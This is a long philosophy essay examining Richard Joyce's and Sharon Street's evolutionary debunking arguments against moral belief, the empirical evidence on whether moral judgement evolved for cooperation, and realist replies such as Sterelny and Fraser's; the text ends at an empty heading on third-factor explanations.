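# Richard Joyce's evolutionary debunking of moral belief and the realist replies

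## Joyce's argument, and how Sharon Street's differs

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that the evolutionary origin of a set of beliefs removes their justification. The best-known examples concern moral beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce argues that moral judgement evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate, that this explanation does not require any moral belief to be true, and that therefore no moral belief is justified. Sharon Street published a related argument in the same year. The two overlap a good deal, and writers often discuss them together, but they start from different evolutionary claims and reach different conclusions.

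Much of the dispute is about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, divides this view into four theses: we should read moral language literally, moral claims express beliefs, some of those beliefs are true, and the truths are independent of minds and languages. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that Hitler's depravity did depend on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists still hold that, given what Hitler did value, he was depraved regardless of what anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it.

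A belief is justified when the person who holds it has adequate grounds for it, whether or not it is true. New information can take that justification away. In an example from Justin Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments*, a man tells you about a new species of bird, and you then learn that he is a pathological liar. You have lost your reason for believing in the bird, though you have no evidence that it does not exist. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Joyce offers the evolutionary history of morality as an undercutting defeater for every moral belief.

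### The hypothesis about evolution

Joyce hypothesises that natural selection gave humans a specialised innate mechanism for acquiring moral beliefs. People who saw cooperation as something required of them, and felt guilty when they let others down, made more reliable partners than people who relied on prudence alone. Culture supplies much of the content of these beliefs, so moral concepts may be innate even if no particular moral belief is.

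In a review of *The Evolution of Morality*, Singer (2006) explains the role of what Joyce calls practical clout, the inescapable authority that moral demands are supposed to have over people, whatever they want. Someone with no interest in getting fit can ignore advice to exercise, but a lack of interest in honesty does not exempt anyone from the demand not to steal. Joyce suggests, adapting a remark of Hume's, that people project their own feelings onto the world and experience them as external demands, and that selection favoured this error because it kept people cooperating.

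Joyce advocates his evolutionary hypothesis provisionally in *Preçis of The Evolution of Morality* (2008), his summary of the book, and then asks what would follow if it were true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* disputes both his hypothesis and Street's.

### From the Napoleon pill to the conclusion

The debunking argument itself is in chapter 6 and starts from a thought experiment in which one pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes them believe that he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce says that this discovery puts your belief "on the dubious list" but does not show it to be false (quoted in Sinclair, *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*).

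The belief in the example is true, since Napoleon did lose at Waterloo. The example therefore shows that a belief can lose its justification without being false, which is what Joyce needs. It differs from the moral case in one important way, because a person with a suspect belief about Waterloo can check it in a history book. In a reconstruction of the debunking argument, Koon includes the explicit premise that we have no second, untainted way of forming moral beliefs against which to check the first.

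An obvious objection is that the pill implants one specific belief, whereas on Joyce's hypothesis evolution supplied only the concepts. Joyce answers with a second pill, the "concept pill", which makes you form beliefs about Napoleon in general. Features of your environment then settle at random which beliefs you form. Joyce thinks that someone who learned they had taken this pill would still have to stop trusting those beliefs.

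That seems right about the case as he describes it, but it depends on the environmental triggers being random. If they included good history lessons, the pill would be harmless. Sinclair notes that debunkers therefore need to assume that whatever else shapes our moral judgements (upbringing, culture, argument) is also unresponsive to moral truth, an assumption that evolutionary biology does not supply.

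Joyce's most important premise is that the evolutionary explanation of moral judgement does not state, imply or assume in the background that our moral judgements are true. He adds that their truth does not enter through moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are, or are made up of, facts that the sciences could study. An example of Sinclair's shows why he needs this addition. Jo thinks that some water has frozen because some H2O has frozen. The explanation never mentions water, but it does not undermine Jo's belief, because water is H2O. Similarly, if wrongness were some natural property that our ancestors were detecting, a biological explanation could involve moral facts without naming them. Joyce argues separately that no natural property has practical clout.

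From these premises he concludes that our moral beliefs come from a process "entirely independent of their truth", and that we have no grounds for them either way. Sinclair reduces the argument to two premises: evolution explains our moral judgements, and the process does not track moral truth. As Sinclair observes, these premises do not entail that the judgements are unjustified. The argument also needs a general principle about justification to connect them to that conclusion. The example of the pills makes it plausible that such a principle exists, but does not establish what it is.

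### Why an evolved origin is not enough

Joyce does not argue that evolved beliefs are unjustified because they evolved, which would undermine nearly everything we believe. A capacity for arithmetic helps its owner only if it gets the sums right, so the explanation of why we have it relies on the truth of the beliefs it produces. In Singer's version of the example, an ancestor who saw three leopards enter a thicket and two come out, and concluded that it was now safe, would have had poor reproductive prospects. Likewise, seeing a predator is useful because the predator is there.

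On Joyce's account, moral beliefs are useful in a different way. If I believe I must return a favour, I return it, and others then keep cooperating with me, whether or not there are any obligations. Sinclair says that selection favoured judgements about boulders partly for what lies upstream of them, their connection with actual boulders, but favoured moral judgements purely for their downstream effects on behaviour.

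Clarke-Doane argues that the contrast with arithmetic fails. Suppose one lion is to the left of the bushes and one is to the right. Of two creatures of the same species, one believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and the other that 1 + 1 = 0. The creature with the wrong sum is more likely to walk out and get eaten. The fact that matters to it is that if exactly one lion is on the left, exactly one is on the right, and no lion is in both places, then exactly two lions are on the left or right. This is a fact about lions, whereas "1 + 1 = 2", read literally, is a claim about numbers, that addition takes 1 and 1 to 2. So an explanation of the creature's fate need not mention that 1 + 1 really is 2, although it seems to have to.

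This fact about lions is a truth of logic, and logicians can state it without referring to numbers. "Exactly one lion is on the left" becomes "something is a lion on the left, and anything that is a lion on the left is identical to it", and they can spell out "exactly two" in the same way. So we can explain why arithmetical belief was useful without assuming any arithmetical truths, which is what Joyce says about moral belief. This would be a serious problem for him, because he accepts in a footnote that if his reasoning also made belief in 1 + 1 = 2 unjustified, that would be a reductio ad absurdum of his argument.

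A debunker has at least two answers. One, from Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is that a logical truth about lions explains only an episode with lions. Creatures that could add did better with lions, cliffs and everything else, and that general fact seems to need a general explanation. Clarke-Doane replies that one could generalise over all properties using second-order logic, but he concedes that many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic about as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. He mentions other devices, including principles about parts and wholes, but doesn't settle on one.

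The other answer is to concede the point about numbers but keep it for counting. The ancestor at the thicket needed a true belief about how many leopards were inside, and nothing in Joyce's story plays the same role for a moral belief. The contrast then survives, but it protects only the practical use of "1 + 1 = 2" and not the literal claim about numbers, which is less than Joyce wanted. Clarke-Doane's earlier paper *Morality and Mathematics* draws the consequence that anyone who rejects moral realism on evolutionary grounds is under pressure to reject realism about mathematics too. Joyce could accept this if he read "1 + 1 = 2" as shorthand for the facts about counting, but if he reads it literally, his own footnote counts against him.

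Clarke-Doane has a further objection, which is more of a problem for Street than for Joyce. Every explanation implies every truth of logic, so our logical beliefs pass the test trivially, but this doesn't explain why they are reliable. He grants, however, that when a well-supported explanation implies that a belief is true, we arguably have evidence for the belief. Joyce's question is about evidence and justification, so that concession supports most of what he uses the leopard example to show.

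### Unjustified is not the same as false

Sinclair reports Joyce's names for three kinds of argument from evolution. "Justification debunking" is meant to show that moral beliefs are unjustified, and "truth debunking" that they are false. "Theory debunking", which is Street's project, is directed at a philosophical theory about morality, such as realism.

In 2006 Joyce argued only that moral beliefs are unjustified. Singer contrasts this with the view of John Mackie, the philosopher most closely associated with error theory. Error theory holds that moral judgements are beliefs and that none of them is true. The two positions can be confused because Joyce also accepts error theory. In an earlier book, *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he argued that moral discourse is hopelessly flawed because nothing in the world has the authority that moral judgements ascribe to it.

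Selim Berker's lecture notes, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), show how the two conclusions fit together in that book. (The notes don't name the book, but their page numbers match the 2001 book and not the 2006 one.) Joyce gives the example of John, who is neurotically paranoid about Sally and would think she was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this, John's judgement gives us no reason to think that Sally is out to get him. But we can conclude that he is probably wrong only if we know independently that Sally is unlikely to be plotting against anyone. In the same way, Joyce can move from "unjustified" to "probably false" only with independent reason to doubt that there are any moral demands.

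Berker finds the independent reason disappointing because it is a version of Gilbert Harman's argument that we never need moral facts to explain anything we observe. If that argument works, it supports the denial of moral truths without appeal to evolution. This seems correct, so the evolutionary story supports at most the claim about justification. Joyce's most recent book separates the issues in a similar way. According to Jaquet's *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (2025), the book offers three independent arguments against moral facts, only one of which depends on the unreliability of moral intuitions.

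### Street's dilemma

Street's argument covers all judgements of value, including what is good or worthwhile and what anyone has reason to do, not only judgements of right and wrong. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of these judgements. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return good treatment. Creatures with the opposite views would have been less likely to survive and raise offspring.

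Street thinks selection directly shaped unreflective tendencies to feel that something is called for, such as a bird may have when it feeds its chicks, rather than beliefs themselves. Those tendencies then influenced the judgements that reflective, language-using creatures came to make. Her argument requires only that very different tendencies would have led to very different judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would presumably think differently about infanticide. Like Joyce, she presents her philosophical argument as conditional on the biology being roughly right.

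Street then asks the realist how these selective pressures relate to the independent truths about value. She argues that neither of the two possible answers is acceptable.

The realist may say that there is no relation, in which case natural selection has pushed our judgements about value in ways that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares us to people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. Some boats might arrive, but only by luck. Most of our judgements about value are then probably mistaken, which she considers far-fetched. A natural reply is that people can reason, and that reasoning works like a compass. Street answers that we assess value judgements only by relying on other value judgements, so if all of them were contaminated at the start, the ones we use to correct the rest are contaminated too.

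Alternatively, the realist may say that there is a relation, and that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested something like this to Street when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Street calls it the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis, to be compared with a rival she calls the adaptive link account. On the rival hypothesis, value judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex links a hot surface to the withdrawal of a hand. She prefers it on three grounds:

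- It is simpler, because it explains the same judgements without positing independent truths about value.
- It is clearer. A fire can burn you if you fail to notice it, but it is obscure what harm would come from failing to notice an irreducibly normative truth. Plenty of truths are useless to an organism, such as truths about very low-frequency electromagnetic waves.
- It explains more. People have a strong tendency to favour their own group over outsiders. The adaptive link account predicts this, whereas a defender of tracking can hardly say that we have the tendency because outsiders really do matter less.

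Street answers three objections to the dilemma. One is that our grasp of value is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics is. She replies that such a specialised capacity is unlikely to have arisen by accident, and that if it did not, the realist must again explain how selection came to favour something connected with truths about value. Another objection, from naturalism, is that if facts about value just are natural facts, perhaps our ancestors could track them as they tracked predators. Street replies that we would have to work out which natural facts those are by relying on the very judgements that selection influenced, so the same question arises about our views on which natural facts are facts about value.

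The remaining realist objection is that pain is bad by its nature, whatever anyone's attitudes, and that it is easy to explain why we evolved to feel and notice it. Street replies that if disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain, the badness of pain depends on an attitude after all. If disliking is not part of pain, a patient on a miracle drug could come to enjoy pain, and it is implausible that the sensation itself would still give that patient a reason to stop it. Selection would also explain why the rest of us dislike such sensations, since they accompany burns and broken bones, so we need not suppose that they are bad independently of our attitudes.

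Realists have most reason to resist Street's claim that tracking is the only relation they can posit between selection and the evaluative truths. She argues briefly that if these truths are independent of our attitudes, and selection did not lead us towards them by tracking, then any match between them and our beliefs is a coincidence. That does not follow if some further fact could explain both the truths and our beliefs.

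### Where the two arguments part

Joyce's hypothesis is about the capacity to make moral judgements, whereas Street's is about tendencies to value particular things. Sinclair points out that the capacity does not explain why anyone makes a given judgement, and that inherited tendencies explain only some of the judgements people make. Joyce has to show that morality is a distinct adaptation, and he restricts it to creatures with language, so chimpanzees make no moral judgements on his view. Street needs no special faculty for morality and can begin with chimpanzees. She says at the end of her paper that her dilemma is not really Darwinian, since any good causal explanation of our values that left out independent truths would raise it. Her argument is therefore less vulnerable than Joyce's to contrary findings in biology, but The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a summary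 of a dissertation, contends that debunkers do better with Joyce's focus on a capacity.

They also draw different conclusions. Joyce concludes that we should lose confidence in our moral beliefs, which is a form of scepticism. Street finds scepticism so implausible that she thinks we should reject whatever leads to it, and she identifies realism as the source. She holds instead that truths about value depend on our attitudes. Her example is constructivism, on which a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state in which she has made her judgements about value coherent with one another. People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that opinion would not survive scrutiny in light of his other values. The view also explains why evolved creatures know a good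 deal about value, because selection helped to form the attitudes on which the truths depend.

Clarke-Doane doubts that evolution could support this last move. If you learn that your informant about the new bird is a liar, you stop believing what he told you, but you don't conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think. Street can reply that we can easily give up a few beliefs about one bird but not all our beliefs about value, and that value may plausibly depend on our attitudes, while it was never plausible that birds do. But this reply relies on a prior conviction that we have some knowledge of value, which Joyce does not grant. He would also regard her alternative to realism as too weak to be morality. Reasons that depend on a person's own attitudes lack practical clout, since someone with sufficiently different attitudes would escape them.

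## Evidence that moral judgement evolved for cooperation

Joyce's argument threatens our actual moral beliefs only if something like his evolutionary hypothesis is true. Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, quotes Joyce's definition of an innate trait as one that "can be given an adaptive explanation in genetic terms". On this definition, people have an innate trait today because the genes behind it gave their ancestors a reproductive advantage. Evidence that morality is useful, or that it exists in every society, is therefore not enough. Joyce also has to show that selection produced a capacity for moral judgement and not just, say, kindness.

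### Kin selection and reciprocity

Kin selection partly explains how helping others could evolve even when it leaves the helper with fewer offspring. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, it spreads when rB − C > 0, where C is the reproductive success the helper loses, B is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related.

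Suppose that an act lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. Full siblings are related by 1/2, so rB is 1.5, which is more than the helper loses, and selection favours the act. First cousins are related by 1/8, so rB is only 0.375 and selection does not favour it. Selection would favour helping a cousin only if the cousin gained more than 8 units.

Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, stress that these quantities matter. If the sibling gained only 1.5, rB would be 0.75 and the rule would no longer favour helping. The rule sometimes predicts conflict even between parents and offspring. So kin selection alone doesn't explain one of Street's main examples, the general belief that the interests of relatives count.

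Reciprocity can explain help between unrelated individuals. Biologists usually model it as a repeated game in which two players each decide whether to help the other. With the same cost of 1 and benefit of 3, players who help each other gain 2 each per round. One strategy that does well is tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. A cheat who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Two tit-for-tat players have 4 each after two rounds, so cheating is the better strategy only if the partners are unlikely to meet again.

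These models explain how helping can evolve, but they leave out much of morality. Nearly all involve two individuals who differ only in strategy, whereas moral rules often apply to larger groups with hierarchies and prior claims to the disputed goods. More importantly, the models explain behaviour but not belief, since an ant that feeds its sisters can satisfy Hamilton's rule without judging anything.

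### Why desires to help might not be enough

On Joyce's account, as Isserow reconstructs it in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* (2019), evolution first gave our ancestors inclinations to help each other, but these were unreliable. Suppose two people have agreed to share what they catch, and one of them catches something while she is alone. She may like her partner and know that keeping the agreement will benefit her in the long run, but the meat is in front of her, and those benefits are distant and hard to picture. If she thinks she has to share the meat, whatever she wants, she is less likely to keep it for herself.

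Joyce treats moral judgement as a device of personal commitment. It also reassures other people, since someone who visibly regards cheating as forbidden is a safer partner. Guilt is central to his account. His "hunch" is that reciprocity started the process, though he allows that selection between groups, probably cultural, may have been a major factor.

This is a plausible account of why a sense of obligation is useful, but emotions might have served the same purpose. Isserow cites Robert Frank's proposal that a person prone to guilt will resist the temptation to betray a hunting partner, and that involuntary signs such as blushing let others see that she is trustworthy. Frank's account requires only emotions, which are much older than the concepts and language that Joyce thinks moral judgement requires. Joyce regards his account as a supplement to Frank's and claims only that moral judgement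 helped enough for selection to favour it. However, a new mechanism is unlikely to evolve where an existing one is good enough, so Joyce needs a reason to think the emotions were inadequate.

Joyce's view that morality requires language makes it harder to show that moral judgement evolved for cooperation. People who talk to each other are already cooperating by sharing information, and language probably could not have developed among creatures with little motivation to cooperate. He could reply that more complicated forms of cooperation came after language and needed a stronger motive. He would then have to say which forms these were and why they needed moral judgement.

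Stich doubts that guilt could have promoted cooperation as Joyce proposes, because people normally feel it after they have done something wrong. His students also told him that the prospect of guilt, which might deter people beforehand, had almost no effect on their decisions, except for decisions about sex among those from religious families. An informal survey of students is weak evidence about our ancestors, but Joyce offers little evidence on the other side.

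Levy and Levy point out that people also face temptation outside cooperation. Someone who should be storing food for the winter may prefer to rest, and the thought that she ought to get on with it would be useful there too. If selection favoured such thoughts wherever people face temptation, Joyce's argument might extend to beliefs about prudence and about what the evidence gives us reason to believe. That would be awkward for Joyce, since his argument itself relies on judgements about what we should believe in light of biology. He can probably resist the extension to evidence. Taking a drop in temperature as a reason to expect bad weather helps people only if it is one, so selection could have favoured true beliefs about evidence.

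### Children, infants and other cultures

Joyce's main developmental evidence comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel and researchers who followed him. They asked children how serious it was to break moral rules, such as a rule against hitting, and conventional rules, such as a rule about what to wear to school. They also asked whether breaking each rule would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. American children of about three already treated harming someone as more serious than breaking a convention, and as wrong whatever the teacher said, but thought that a teacher could change a convention.

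If children everywhere drew this distinction at about the same age, without instruction, that would be good evidence that it is innate. The evidence would also concern moral judgement specifically, because independence from authority is part of what Joyce means by practical clout. But the studies that Levy and Levy review make it doubtful that the distinction is universal or that it develops early. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described offensive but private acts to people in Brazil and the United States, such as a man having sex with a chicken carcass before cooking and eating it. Brazilians tended to call the act immoral, while Americans tended to find it repellent but only unconventional. People of different social classes also differed in this way.

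Haidt's results show only that people disagree about where morality ends and convention begins. In 2007 Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked about serious harms, including whipping, the abuse of prisoners and slavery, and found that people tended to treat their wrongness as dependent on authority. This is worse for Joyce, because harm ought to be the clearest case of a moral wrong. A 1990 review by Gabennesch also found that the distinction between morality and convention often appears much later than Turiel thought, in some studies not until the late teens, which leaves plenty of time for children to learn it from other people.

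Stich concludes that the moral/conventional distinction, as Turiel described it, is a myth. A more cautious reading is that most people distinguish some wrongs from mere breaches of custom, but where they grew up strongly affects which wrongs they treat this way and how they draw the distinction.

Experiments with infants could be more informative, since infants have had less time to learn from others. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying to climb a hill, a second that helped it and a third that hindered it. The infants preferred the helper. In a later version, a puppet tried to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate the box result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment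 with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020).

The largest test is *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a preregistered study in which 37 laboratories on five continents ran the hill experiment to a common standard. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. In the condition with social characters, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper, about what chance would produce.

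Hamlin's group has since reported mixed results with a different scenario. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants with online puppet shows across three experiments. Infants looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. When puppets acted out of character in one of five episodes, the preference became unreliable or disappeared. Woo and colleagues maintain that infants' general preference for helpful characters is robust in meta-analyses that include the failed replications. They may be right, because those analyses pool many scenarios and measures, but the hill experiment no longer provides good evidence for the preference.

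Even a robust preference would give Joyce little support. An infant who reaches for the helper may simply like it, or expect to fare better with it, and neither is a moral judgement in Joyce's sense. The preference might be an innate ingredient of morality, but Frank's account and several others would also predict such an ingredient.

Studies of adults in different societies are more relevant to Street's claim that selection shaped the content of our values. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Ensminger and Henrich reported in 2014 on this and similar games in a broad sample of societies, and earlier experiments by Henrich and colleagues covered 15 small-scale societies. The offers people made and accepted varied substantially. Levy and Levy infer that reciprocity is a common theme in morality but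 that no norm of reciprocity is universal. Street can accept this, because she claims only that we share some basic tendencies, but the more variation she accepts, the less those tendencies explain.

Even a universal rule need not be innate. Every society probably restricts harm in some way, though they differ widely about whom one may harm and when. Intelligent creatures who live together might all work out such a restriction for themselves, much as people in hot countries cover their heads in the sun.

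### Norms learned from the surrounding culture

Stich and Chandra Sripada's model explains much of this evidence without positing a specifically moral faculty. In their model, one mechanism identifies the rules that those around a person enforce with punishment, works out what the rules require, and stores them. Another gives people an intrinsic motivation to follow the stored rules and to punish anyone who breaks them. Stich thinks that this explains a good deal of practical clout. It also explains Turiel's results, because once a child has stored the rule against hitting, imagining that the teacher permits hitting does not remove her motivation to follow the rule, so she still says that hitting is wrong.

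The model better explains the variety of moral rules. Most societies regulate food, sex, the disposal of the dead and deference to people of high rank, as well as cooperation. Joyce gives cooperation priority, but Stich sees no argument for this beyond the hunch about reciprocity.

Stich also argues that Joyce's definition of moral judgement is too demanding for moral judgement to be universal. For example, Joyce thinks that a moral judgement depends on a linguistic convention by which the speaker expresses both a belief and a commitment to some standard. He says that people make moral judgements in every known society, and mentions the precepts in the epic of Gilgamesh and the Egyptian Book of the Dead. Stich replies that we know almost nothing about the relevant linguistic conventions in those societies. The texts show that people had rules, which is all that Stich's own model requires.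 He suspects that judgements of Joyce's kind occur only in relatively recent Western and Western-influenced cultures.

Some parts of morality may still be innate. Stich's model leaves open how the mechanisms for learning and following rules evolved, and they may have evolved partly because they helped people cooperate. He objects to the claim that selection produced moral judgement as such. Brain imaging gives his objection some support. In a study by Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues that Levy and Levy discuss, participants judged scenarios involving harm, dishonesty or disgust, and no brain area was active in all and only judgements of moral wrongness. But this is weak evidence against moral judgement being an adaptation, since selection can also put old mechanisms to new uses.

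Levy and Levy likewise give culture the larger role in their case against Street. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within a few centuries, which is too fast for natural selection. They also suspect that Street chose convenient examples. Many people believe that they should avoid eating meat or protect future generations, though it is hard to see how these beliefs help anyone reproduce. A belief that one may kill one's stepchildren might well help, but few people hold it. Street attributes such cases to culture and reflection, which can lead people far from their evolved tendencies. This reply is reasonable, but it makes her hypothesis hard to test unless she can say in advance which beliefs selection should explain.

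How much this damages the debunking argument depends on whether culture is better than natural selection at finding moral truths. Levy and Levy think it could be, because people who learn from each other can respond to evidence and consistency, as they do in science. On Stich's model, however, children absorb whatever rules the people around them enforce, so they would learn a rule against talking to women as easily as a rule against cruelty. A debunker could therefore base the argument on this mechanism instead of natural selection. The debunker would then have to show that societies do not gradually discard false moral rules, and neither Joyce's nor Street's evolutionary hypothesis supports that claim.

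### A debunking argument from ignorance

Isserow agrees that the evidence for Joyce's and Street's hypotheses is poor, but doesn't think this should reassure realists. She compares these hypotheses with the biologist Francisco Ayala's proposal that moral judgement is a by-product of the abilities to foresee consequences, rank some things as more desirable than others, and choose between courses of action. Ayala suggests foresight evolved because it helped people make tools. Many realists think we discover moral truths by general reasoning, so his account would suit them.

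Isserow finds problems with Ayala's account too. For example, it neglects the empathy we share with other apes. She thinks that the available evidence cannot settle which account is right, and that there are probably others nobody has thought of yet. Joyce himself has written about innateness in human psychology that "we really don't know yet".

Isserow then argues that this ignorance itself threatens moral knowledge. In her example, Leia takes part in an experiment in which some people receive a placebo and others a drug that makes their beliefs about colours unrelated to the actual colours. The drug has no other symptoms, and Leia does not know which pill she took or how many people received each. She looks at a square and judges that it is yellow. Isserow says that Leia does not know the square is yellow, even if she had the placebo, because she has to suspend judgement about whether she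 formed this belief reliably. We are in the same position with our moral beliefs if they may or may not have a debunking history and we cannot tell which. Suspending judgement about their reliability gives us an undercutting defeater for them.

In Joyce's pill cases someone discovers that he took the pill, whereas Leia knows only that she may have. Isserow's argument therefore needs much less biological evidence. But it still assumes that a debunking history would deprive us of moral knowledge, which many realists deny. It also requires us to be as uncertain about the origins of our moral beliefs as Leia is about whether she took the drug. If she learned that only one participant in a thousand received it, she could reasonably go on trusting her eyes. Isserow thinks we cannot assign definite probabilities to the rival histories. That seems fair about the biology, but someone with independent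 grounds for trusting moral beliefs might not need to suspend judgement, and Isserow presents her conclusion as conditional for reasons like this.

### If moral facts are facts about cooperation

A moral naturalist can accept Joyce's hypothesis and deny that it undermines moral belief. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) observe that some rules make cooperation stable and profitable and others wreck it, whatever anyone thinks about them. They identify moral truths with the maxims that belong to near-optimal sets of rules, which generate large benefits from cooperation and distribute them fairly enough that almost everyone has an incentive to keep cooperating. People who recognised these truths would have chosen better partners, and others would have been more willing to cooperate with them. This answers Street's complaint that it is unclear why noticing moral truths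 would benefit anyone.

Sterelny and Fraser describe several ways in which people could have come to accept moral rules because they are true. Children notice and care how others react to what they do. People can see how neighbours with different rules fare. Groups whose rules support cooperation tend to do better than groups whose rules don't. If the facts about cooperation had been different, our beliefs would probably have been different too. Sterelny and Fraser conjecture that we would feel differently about cruelty if people could cooperate only where cruel punishments were widely supported.

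They claim only a partial vindication, because people also adopt rules to fit in with their neighbours, which can benefit them even when the rules are bad. They compare moral belief to ancient astronomy. Ancient people were badly wrong about the planets, which they thought included the sun and moon, but they could navigate and keep calendars by the sky because they had many of the details right. Belief in witches brought no such practical success, since burning supposed witches did nothing to prevent crop failures.

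Levy and Levy mention similar replies by David Copp, and by Peter Carruthers and Scott James, who in 2008 proposed evolutionary accounts meant to be compatible with realism. According to Wilkins and Griffiths in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Carruthers and James do not need to show that selection tracked moral facts, because they do not think moral truth consists in the kind of facts that selection would need to track.

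What supports cooperation may not match what is right, which is a difficulty for Sterelny and Fraser. Wilkins and Griffiths quote Darwin's remark that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". If the best rules for cooperation among such people included killing brothers, it seems that they really would have this duty. Sterelny and Fraser might accept that, since they think that moral facts depend on what we are like. The problem is more pressing for human groups, because members of a group might cooperate very well with each other while exploiting weak outsiders. One could insist that only cooperation that includes outsiders counts, but this looks like a moral judgement, and Street would ask where it came from.

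Joyce replies that facts about cooperation lack practical clout. For example, a man might be able to rob a stranger undetected and not care about the cooperation that a rule against theft protects. The rule may well belong to every good set of rules, but that seems to give him no reason to obey it now, whereas a moral demand is supposed to bind him regardless. The blog post *morality and evolution 2 moral facts* agrees with Sterelny and Fraser about cooperation but similarly objects that their facts are instrumental, whereas people appeal to rules such as "murder is wrong" as ends in themselves.

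Sterelny and Fraser largely concede the point about authority. They say a moral claim's power to motivate us is not part of its content. They call our commitment to moral rules "ballistic", meaning that we care about the rules without working out each time whether following them benefits us. This explains why most thieves would feel some reluctance, but it doesn't give a thief who feels no reluctance a reason not to steal.

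Whether the concession is fatal depends on how essential practical clout is to morality. If it is only part of a mistaken theory about moral demands, we can reject the theory and still believe in the demands, just as people gave up ancient theories about Mars without denying that Mars exists. If it is part of what "wrong" means, then the property Sterelny and Fraser have identified is real but isn't wrongness. Joyce's evidence that moral thinking everywhere involves practical clout came largely from research in Turiel's tradition, and the later studies have weakened it.

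Stich suspects that such thinking is local and recent. If he is right, Joyce loses both his evolutionary hypothesis and his general objection to naturalism. Joyce could still say that modern Western people think of morality in this way, and that facts about cooperation cannot make their beliefs true. But he would have to support that by examining what they mean by moral words, and the evolution of cooperation would have little to do with it.

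## Philosophical arguments that moral belief can survive its origins

Even if Joyce is right about evolution, and moral facts are not just facts about cooperation, he still needs a principle that connects the origin of moral beliefs to a lack of justification. The simplest candidate is that a belief is unjustified if we can explain why people hold it without assuming that it is true. Sinclair rejects this principle with a counterexample. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise has not happened yet, so it plays no part in explaining our belief. The debunker therefore needs another reason to think that moral beliefs are unjustified.

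### Sensitivity and Jones's torturing

One proposal is that moral beliefs are insensitive to the truth. A sensitive belief is one the person would not hold if it were false. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but her belief is insensitive because she would have read the same time at any other hour. The debunker says that evolution would similarly have given us the same moral beliefs whatever the moral truth had been.

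Sinclair replies using the example of our judgement that Jones is wrong to torture someone. We can explain this judgement without assuming it is true, by saying that evolution gave us a capacity for moral judgement and that Jones is causing unwanted agony. But if his act is wrong because of the agony, it would have to cause no agony in order not to be wrong, and then we would not judge it wrong. So the judgement is sensitive even though we can explain it this way.

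This reasoning assumes two moral claims, that Jones's act is wrong and that the agony makes it wrong. Sinclair admits that this is unsettling but thinks it is legitimate because the debunker has the burden of proof. The debunker claimed that the evolutionary explanation implies that moral beliefs are insensitive, and one possible case where the explanation holds and the belief is sensitive refutes this. That is logically correct, but it doesn't show that any of our actual moral beliefs are sensitive.

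A debunker can also keep all the natural facts fixed and vary only the moral ones, as McKay (2023) describes in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*. In one such case, Jones causes just as much agony, but causing agony is not wrong. Our ancestors would have evolved in the same way, and we would still condemn him. Most realists think this situation is impossible, since they take basic moral truths to be necessary. McKay needs only the weaker claim that our concepts don't rule it out.

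This kind of insensitivity is probably not always a fault. Our concepts don't rule out that water isn't H2O, and if it weren't, Jo would still believe that the water in her pipes had frozen whenever the H2O froze. That doesn't undermine her belief. But chemists have evidence that water is H2O, whereas our evidence that agony makes acts wrong seems to consist of moral judgements. The dispute therefore shifts from the judgement about Jones to the general moral principle behind it.

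Sensitivity is also questionable as a general requirement for justification. A detective with excellent evidence against an innocent suspect may be justified in thinking him guilty, but her belief isn't sensitive, because she holds it even though it is false.

### Third-factor explanations

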